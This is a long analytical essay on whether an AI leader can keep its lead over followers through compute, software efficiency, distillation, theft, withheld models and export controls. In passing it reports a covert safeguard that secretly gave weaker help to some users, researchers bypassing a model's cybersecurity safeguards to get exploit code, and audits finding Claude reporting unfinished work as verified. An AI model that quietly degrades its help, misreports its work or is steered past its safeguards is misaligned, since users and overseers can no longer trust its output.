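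The same calculation for other amounts of compute gives these results. The column with a at 0.3 uses Davidson and Houlden's central guess.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Final position if a = 0.3 | Final position if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 16 months behind | 30 months behind |
| One fifth | 11 months behind | 19 months behind |
| Half | 7 months behind | 9 months behind |
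| Equal | 4 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 2.5 times | 1 month behind | About level |
| 8 times | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead |

If a is 1.40, the average that Chan and colleagues took from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, a follower with a fifth of the compute would finish almost nine years late. So the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a follower with less compute always falls further behind in this model, which means compute can widen a lead as well as cap it.

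In Whitfill and Wu's first version, this holds for any σ. A company with a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as much compute for experiments has a fifth of the research input, whether or not the two can replace each other. A shortage of experiments would lengthen the leader's 12 months, but the follower would still need 5^a times as long. This removes much of the tension in Anthropic's claim that a lack of chips holds back Chinese companies while the leader accelerates, because the leader can have enough compute to speed up while a follower with a fifth as much goes much more slowly.

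A follower with less compute might still improve its software as fast as the leader does if progress is limited by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its own largest model. A follower that trains models a fifth as large can run just as many of these experiments. Its models would be weaker, though, because it would be training them on less hardware.

A rougher method gives a shorter lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, about how long a company needs to increase its compute tenfold at recent growth rates. The growth equation gives 30 months for the same ratio if a is 0.5, partly because it assumes that the follower copies nothing from the leader. How much a follower can copy depends on how much of the leader's know-how stays private.

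### Could followers pool their compute?

In the table of lags, a follower with 2.5 times the leader's compute catches up or almost does. OpenAI's four American rivals would have about 2.5 times OpenAI's compute if they merged. Followers with eight times the leader's compute, roughly the ratio of the rest of the world's compute to OpenAI's, could start four months late and still finish first. So a leader with a tenth of the world's compute can't stay ahead if everyone else works as one project.

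Followers that work separately don't get this benefit. With a at 0.5, Google DeepMind would finish 4 or 5 months behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI about 12 months behind, no matter how much compute they had in total. To pool it, rivals would have to share their methods, their models and eventually the profits. In 2026 some of the compute went to a company near the front instead, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. A follower with weaker models can earn more by renting its chips to a stronger company than by using them itself.

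Google could pool compute without needing a rival to agree. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and nearly three times what OpenAI uses. But Google rents much of this to other companies, including Anthropic, and needs some of the rest for its other products. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their shares depend on cloud companies, which could keep more of it for themselves once their contracts allow.

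Governments could also pool compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount concentrated in a single project matters most, and that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States does. The forecast gives the United States about five times China's compute but puts China only three to six months behind, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that China can give one high-priority project enough chips to train a competitive model, though this leaves fewer for other developers and for customers.

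This would help China only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, and says this would be about a third of China's compute. The total would then be around 2 million, so a Chinese project would have needed nearly every AI chip in the country to match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Europe has less to pool. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects European AI data centres to have about 2 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026, close to the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had a year earlier.

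### Do export controls make the cap one-sided?

American export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. They can reduce a Chinese follower's compute without reducing an American leader's. In the growth equation with a at 0.5, cutting a follower's compute from a fifth of the leader's to a tenth would lengthen its final lag from 19 months to 30.

By Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's largest chip designer, won't soon make up the difference. Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output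 could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11%.

The controls have gaps, as the smuggling estimate suggests. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres outside China, which the rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. And the American government can loosen the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warns in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that allowing sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, could significantly erode the American advantage. Such sales matter more when chips are scarce, and CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, reports that by 2026 chip production was limiting new AI computing capacity. Selling more chips to one country therefore largely means fewer for others.

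Export controls don't hold back an American follower. If OpenAI leads, Google and Anthropic can buy the same chips, and they are much closer to it in compute than any Chinese company is. The controls can therefore widen an American company's lead over Chinese companies, but they don't lift the cap on its lead over other American companies. If a Chinese company took the lead, the controls would hold back the leader.

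### Can software make up for missing hardware?

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a video for its stock-market flotation that its software gives it an advantage in compute (transcript in Willison 2026, a software developer's blog). It said that its compute multipliers, the efficiency gains Amodei had described, "stack". It believes Claude will find them entirely by itself, and faster and faster, as the company approaches recursive self-improvement.

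Anthropic was selling shares at the time and had a strong incentive to present its advantage as lasting. In the passage Willison transcribed, it doesn't say how many multipliers it has found or how quickly it finds them. Stacking means that two multipliers of 2 make a multiplier of 4, which is as true for a follower as for the leader. Multipliers therefore widen a lead only if the leader finds them faster than its rivals and keeps them private. Claude can keep finding them faster only if it overcomes diminishing returns.

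Software improvements can still offset a moderate shortage of hardware. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Amodei had written that leading companies regularly find improvements that make their compute go about 1.2 times as far, and two of these that OpenAI lacked would almost have made up the difference. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, the skill that matters most for automated research, Epoch AI had Anthropic ahead by 167 to 164. Better software is only one possible reason Anthropic did so well with less compute, since it was also getting more compute during 2026.

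A fivefold shortage of compute would be much harder to make up. If software efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in early 2025, a company needs about 14 months of progress to gain a factor of five. Cunningham and colleagues report slower long-run progress, with the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, falling 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At that average rate, a fivefold gain takes about 21 months. A company with a fifth of its rival's compute would therefore need to be 14 to 21 months ahead in software just to draw level, and to keep that lead while its rival did research with five times the compute. Some improvements, such as the transformer, also work better at large scale, so the same discovery can be worth more to the company with more chips.

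AI can also give a company access to more hardware. AI chips from different makers need different software, and Anthropic says that adapting its systems to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026 it had its Mythos model adapt Claude to run on chips from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, and the model finished in three days with almost no human help. When chips are scarce, a company that can use any kind has more sellers to choose from, but it still has to buy or rent the chips. Despite its multipliers, Anthropic was on course to pay SpaceXAI almost as much for one year's use of the Colossus chips as OpenAI had spent on all its compute in 2025.

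## Can followers copy a leader that improves itself?

A company with fewer chips than the leader can save some research by copying what the leader has already discovered. It can rebuild the leader's methods from papers and released products, train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model or the methods. Copying shrinks a lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about rivals with a tenfold difference in compute, which remains tenfold if both adopt the same trick.

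### Rebuilding the leader's methods

Followers have often rebuilt new methods quickly. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI showing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Once researchers know an idea works, they can concentrate on it and avoid trying many approaches that fail.

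*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that has repeated three times since 2022. One company pulls ahead with a new kind of model, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. The paper says that "nothing stays secret forever," especially once distillation is taken into account.

A follower still has to do much of the work itself. Even if it knew the full training recipe on the day the leader released a model, a large training run might take another three months. It also has to run experiments to work out the recipe. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from research. The leader can also learn from its followers, most easily from those that publish their methods and release their models. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying could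 make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

Automated research would help followers with part of the work of copying a leader. An AI agent can read a paper and write the code to test its idea, but running the test still requires chips. But automation could also make the leader's products harder to learn from. Anyone who used o1 could see its main idea, which was to reason at length before answering. If automated researchers instead find thousands of small improvements, outsiders who use the new model will see only the combined effect.

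### How much of the know-how is secret?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much know-how stays inside companies. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted this equation:

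log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect is the improvement that all developers shared. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better one company's models do than other companies' models with the same compute. The remainder is what sets a model apart from others by the same company.

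A developer in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach a given score as one in late 2024. This figure comes from the period effect, which was 0.69 by the end, converted into compute as 10^(0.69/0.79). In the estimates, all of this gain came by mid-2024, which could mean that companies had started to share less or that the estimates are noisy.

Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom.

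Compute mattered more among the best models. The top score rose from 30%, for Meta's Llama 2, to 85%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute, and calculate that growth in compute alone could explain the whole rise. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute, and that diffusion "may be slower than often assumed" because private know-how is a real part of efficiency.

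The data don't fully support the conclusion about diffusion. The equation gives each company one developer effect for the whole two and a half years, so it can't show whether rivals copied a technique within three months or never did. Microsoft and Nvidia have the highest efficiency estimates, but they did not have the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are estimated to be roughly ten and nine times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage.

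Some of the "secret sauce" also comes from copying stronger models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, the stronger models used in distillation, among its possible sources. They highlight Nvidia's Minitron 4B as the smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest score. Nvidia made it by shrinking a larger model of its own and then distilling the original into it, but the study's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

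The evidence on compute is stronger, and it held up without the models whose size was known only from outside estimates. It suggests that a follower could learn all the leader's methods and still fall behind for lack of chips. But the study excludes reasoning models and ends in March 2025, before AI did much of the research at leading companies.

### How distillation works

With distillation, the follower doesn't need to know how the leader trained its model. It needs only access to the model's answers:

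1. The follower writes or collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the leader's model, the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get that.
3. It removes wrong or badly written answers.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved text piece by piece, as it would with text from the internet.

In the original technique, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so rivals have to learn from the text alone.

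Distilling a model doesn't take much text by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The RLHF Book lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* describes OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples with 1.2 million tasks and about 10 billion tokens.

Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 7 billion parameters, the student scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions where guessing would score 25%, the student scored 49% and R1 scored 72%. A written solution to a mathematics problem shows each step, so the student can learn the procedure from examples. The science questions also require facts, which a small model has less room to store and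 which the teacher's answers may never include.

Long tasks are also difficult because a student working through a large program will make mistakes that its teacher didn't, and the teacher's transcripts won't show how to recover from them. The student has to practise through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that producing those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's outputs can't replace them. So a follower that distils still needs a lot of chips.

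Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a company enters a new field. In *How distillation is used today*, he gives the example of a physics test on which American models are far ahead. A follower could use a frontier model's answers to get started, but would then have to do a lot of further training itself. The best model is often not the best teacher. Open projects have struggled to improve results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

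Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound. A cut that large could offset much of a fivefold shortage of chips for training, though the follower would still have fewer chips to run experiments and serve customers.

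### The accusations against Chinese developers

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an industry body, distinguishes this from distillation without the owner's permission. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

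Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On 10 June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. The letter cited 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows the number of exchanges for each developer with a published count.

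| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
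| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

The American government made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April of campaigns that let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency said in a joint warning that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to the news site CyberScoop.

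China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese developers (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). In June, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime had called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder", the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

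None of these counts measures how much better the Chinese models became. In February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's might total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges in July alone would total 120 to 300 billion tokens, so his conclusion about DeepSeek no longer holds.

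But companies may not have trained on everything they collected. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had, and that Moonshot was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. Anthropic also says its research found that fewer exchanges than these developers collected can bring a significant gain, but it gives no figures. It sells the models in question and supports export controls, so it has reasons to stress the threat. Still, the developers probably gained something, since they would be unlikely to keep collecting so much text if it were useless.

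### Hiding the reasoning

The leader can make its outputs less useful for training. A model's reasoning is especially valuable to a follower because it shows how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's reasoning models don't show theirs by default. Google stopped showing Gemini's, and Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped letting new accounts change earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude has reasoned. Anthropic runs programs that look for signs of distillation, blocks the requests they catch, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

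These measures work up to a point. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after safeguards spoiled the results. But Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, so one company's defences may only push followers to other models. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation entirely while companies sell access to their models, and followers can also learn from open-weight models, which have no such defences. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, and would most hurt independent companies that lack the data that companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have.

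Keeping a model private is more effective. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. A leader that earns enough from its older models could keep its best one for its own research, leaving followers only the older ones to learn from. The leader would give up the income from selling its best model, and its staff would still know how to build it.

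### Stealing the model or the methods

A thief who copies a model's parameters, also called its weights, gets everything the model can do, including the facts and skills that distillation transfers badly. The thief can also see the model's full reasoning and can steal a model the leader has never released. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises its study with RAND, which identified 38 ways to steal weights. The study set out five levels of security, because defences that stop an opportunistic criminal may not stop a government.

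A follower that steals the leader's model weights still needs chips to run the model, and it doesn't get the training data or the methods for building a successor. Stolen weights also go out of date sooner when the leader speeds up. If the leader's effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, a model stolen six months ago has a tenth of the leader's current effective compute, so a follower that relied on theft would have to steal often to stay close.

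Stolen methods stay useful longer than stolen weights. A training trick that doubles efficiency may fit on a few pages, and the thief can use it in every later model. But the thief still has to pay for its own training run, and stealing the method doesn't give it more chips. In a separate study, RAND found 44 ways to steal such insights. It concluded that insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely through a company, but that companies can greatly reduce the risk with practical steps.

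Automated research makes both kinds of theft more tempting, because a stolen model could do research for the thief. The value of stolen methods depends on how fast thieves can work. If a spy steals the leader's latest methods once a year and research becomes ten times faster, the leader makes ten times as many discoveries between thefts. Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, but AI systems that are good at hacking could narrow that difference.

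### Can copying keep pace?

Those who expect copying to erode a lead emphasise how cheap it is. If followers can reproduce each generation of models for a fraction of the original cost, the leader pays for research that its rivals use. The leader may also lose customers to cheap copies, and with them money for the next generation. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it complains about free-riding, as does Anthropic when it says that distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing the same abilities independently.

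The opposing argument is that a copier always needs something to copy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, in remarks carried by ABC News, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) has a similar worry in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Stronger American models used to help Chinese developers too, because they were better models to distill. Now American companies are restricting distillation while using their best models in their own research. Qi thinks a steady delay could turn into a difference in research speed, though he sees too little evidence to say that it has.

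Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a model distilled from another sometimes overtakes it. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than its larger Opus, and he credits much of this to internal distillation from Opus. A follower that copies well and adds its own discoveries could pass the leader in the same way, if it has the chips for its own training.

The two arguments are otherwise compatible, because one is about how much copying costs and the other about how long it takes. Even if copying is cheap, the capability gap widens when the leader speeds up and copying takes as long as before. If the leader goes from one new generation every six months to one every two months, and copying still takes six, the follower falls from one generation behind to three. To stay one generation behind, it would have to copy each one in two months.

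Followers can quickly collect the data they need to copy a model. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Alibaba reached almost 3 million exchanges a day. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that rate would produce the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 in one to three hours. Training takes far longer, and the follower can't start copying until the leader releases a model. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic waited about 114 days before releasing Fable.

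A follower that waits 114 days and then trains for three months lags the leader by nearly seven months. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the leader would have about 2.2 times as much as the follower by then, and if it grows a hundredfold, about 13 times. So the follower falls further behind during the leader's pre-release testing when progress is fast.

Followers may be getting faster too. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era, open-weight models have caught up in about half the time they took in the previous one. By a METR estimate that Qi cites, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that pace, halving the lag would leave the capability gap almost unchanged. If progress became ten times as fast, a seven-month lag would have to shrink to three weeks to keep the gap from growing, and a single training run can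 take three months.

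## Can followers automate their own research with models already released?

A follower can use the leader's model to do research, as well as copy it. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the estimates of r and σ discussed earlier, has based an objection on this. If OpenAI's GPT-6 helps build GPT-7, which helps build GPT-8, a rival could buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9. The rival would then be ahead, having spent far less on research because it never paid to develop the earlier models. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

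The objection is somewhat overstated. OpenAI had GPT-8 first and could already be using it to build GPT-9. A company that rents GPT-8 can use it for research, but doesn't get its parameters or the methods used to build it. If a rival's own best model is only as good as GPT-6, the rival still has to work out what made GPT-7 and GPT-8 better, though with a much better assistant than OpenAI had when it built them.

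Even so, a weaker version of the objection is enough to hurt the leader. If both companies use the same AI for research, the leader loses the advantage that was supposed to widen its lead.

### What renting the leader's model changes

Davidson and Houlden's growth equation suggests that when r is above 1, a leader normally improves faster than its follower. But a follower that rents the leader's model gets labour as good as the leader's while its own improvements are still relatively easy to find.

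Suppose the leader's software is four times as good as the follower's, both have the same chips, and a is 0.3 and b is 0.25, Davidson and Houlden's central values. If the follower uses only its own model, the leader improves about 7% faster and the gap slowly widens. If the follower can use the leader's best model on equal terms, the follower improves about 41% faster and the gap closes, even though r is still 1.2.

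In practice the leader may have more compute and may keep its best model back. The gap then settles at a level that depends on both:

final gap = (compute ratio × withheld ratio)^r

The compute ratio is how many times as many AI researchers of equal quality the leader can run. The withheld ratio is how many times better the leader's internal software is than the best model the follower can use. With r at 1.2, the leader's software ends up this many times as good as the follower's:

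| Leader's compute, compared with the follower's | Nothing withheld | Internal model twice as good | Internal model four times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 (level) | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 times | 6.9 | 16 | 36 |

The formula leaves out every other kind of copying, and it treats a smarter AI as a larger number of ordinary ones, which may understate what the leader gains from a better model. But it shows that access to the leader's models can keep a gap from widening indefinitely. Without that access, the withheld ratio grows with the gap, and if r is above 1, the gap never stops widening.

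A delay in releasing a model, like any other lag, sets followers back more when progress is fast. With equal chips, a four-month delay leads to a final gap of about 1.7 if software improves fourfold a year, and about 6.3 if it improves a hundredfold.

### What the leader can hold back, and what that costs

One reply to Whitfill is that the leader need not sell its best model. It could keep that model for its own work and sell a weaker one, or one that is excellent at a few things but poor at AI research. It could also sell only what the model produces, or limit how much outsiders can use the model, which would hurt a follower that needs to run thousands of automated researchers at once.

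A leader that keeps its best model to itself loses feedback as well as income from sales. MiniMax says suggestions from users and developers after it released its first M2 model pushed it to speed up its work on later ones. A company's staff can also test a model, but not on as many kinds of work as millions of customers do.

A leader can keep some of that income by selling a restricted model. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would sell its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity skills to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some people in the industry want to go further, according to Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They suggest keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving customers products for business, science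 or mathematics. A product that designs drugs can earn a lot of money without helping a rival write training code. But the leader would have to build a separate product for each field, and it would lose customers whose work fits none of them.

High prices alone are unlikely to stop followers from automating their research. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Chan and colleagues allow about 500,000 tokens for up to a day's research work, which would cost at most $25 at those prices. Heavy users spend much more. In a chart from OpenAI that Willison reproduces, the typical OpenAI researcher was using roughly $600 of AI a day by late August 2026. A follower with 1,000 researchers could match that for about $150 million a year, well below the $1 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research compute in 2024.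 Limiting how much customers can use would hold followers back more than a high price would, and the leader would lose less by doing so if it was already short of chips and could use the freed ones for research.

All of these options share a weakness: the follower can use the best model that anyone will sell it, whether or not it is the leader's. If Anthropic withholds its best model and OpenAI sells one nearly as good, Anthropic loses the sales and followers are barely worse off.

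### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic tried a technical answer to Whitfill's question on 9 June 2026 by releasing one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, which according to the launch announcement cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a separate AI system called a classifier flags a request on one of these subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

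The announcement left out a safeguard described in the system card, the 319-page document of test results and safety information released with the model: Fable 5 would also give less effective help to anyone developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or using a slightly retrained version. The original wording, which Willison quotes, named three examples of affected work: building the systems for the first stage of training, building the infrastructure to train on many chips at once, and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

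Those percentages are weak evidence of how much the safeguard would slow followers. Only a handful of organisations train frontier models, so the safeguard could affect all of them and still affect only a tiny share of Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company adopted the policy because it feared that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop the companies most willing to break it.

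The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from open-source researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic staff. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher cited earlier on distillation, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, said concentrating these abilities would slow science.

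Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected most directly to the effect on the race. He argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. In his view, anyone who really wanted to slow self-improvement would bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

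Howard's rule would narrow the leader's advantage, but it wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing, as he claimed it would. Eventually a follower would use the top model to build a better one. The ban would then apply to that company, and the others would start catching up with it. Howard might be happy with that, since he doesn't want to slow self-improvement.

Anthropic backed down within about a day. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June it revised the system card. In its apps, requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. For software developers who connect to Claude directly, the default would be to block the request and give a reason. Anthropic warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests by mistake.

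The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, since Anthropic could still use the full model for AI research and its rivals could not. The company's stated reason doesn't fully explain that arrangement. If the worry was about developers with poor safeguards, Anthropic could have exempted those with good ones. It offered vetted outsiders fuller access for cybersecurity and planned to do the same for biology, but the launch announcement included nothing similar for AI development. Safety and commercial interest both favoured the policy, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced it.

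### How much did the restriction cost followers?

Anthropic's own tests give a partial answer. In June it re-ran the test in which Claude speeds up the training of a small AI system, this time on a single type of processor, because a bug had made earlier results depend on the hardware. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, made training about 70 times faster. Opus 4.8, which answers the flagged requests, made it 33 times faster, and the still older Opus 4.7 made it 51 times faster. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvement, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A follower could probably close part of the gap with Mythos 5 by telling Opus 4.8 to keep going or by using Opus 4.7.

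The full model had limits too. Anthropic found that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, but that Mythos 5 was far from doubling the company's overall rate of progress. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic also reviewed a sample of 886 everyday uses at the company and found 41 cases in which Claude stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. If unrestricted use fell well short of doubling Anthropic's rate of progress, a follower that had to use Opus 4.8 for some of its work lost less than a twofold speedup.

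Experts on China expected a larger effect. Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude there, though developers routinely get around the ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own model development with Anthropic's latest model. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports his view that the new restrictions were much harder to evade than the old ones. Anthropic's own count of suspected distillation suggests that Chinese developers still reached Claude on a large scale that July, but it doesn't show that they could get Fable to help with a training run. However, much of AI research is ordinary programming, debugging and data analysis, which the safeguard wasn't meant to affect.

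### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The reason for the controls was cybersecurity, not AI research. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the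 government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The episode showed the risk to followers of depending on a rented model. The government took Fable away from American followers as abruptly as from Chinese ones, for a reason unrelated to how either was using it. A government that wanted to protect a national lead could cut followers off deliberately. The drawback is that the leader would lose its foreign customers, and its domestic ones too unless it could tell them apart.

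Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that followers have already downloaded. The developer can't switch on a classifier later, and the leader can't see what anyone does with the model. Followers need their own chips to run it, but they can always use the best open-weight model for research, however much a leader withholds.

### Followers that automate their own research

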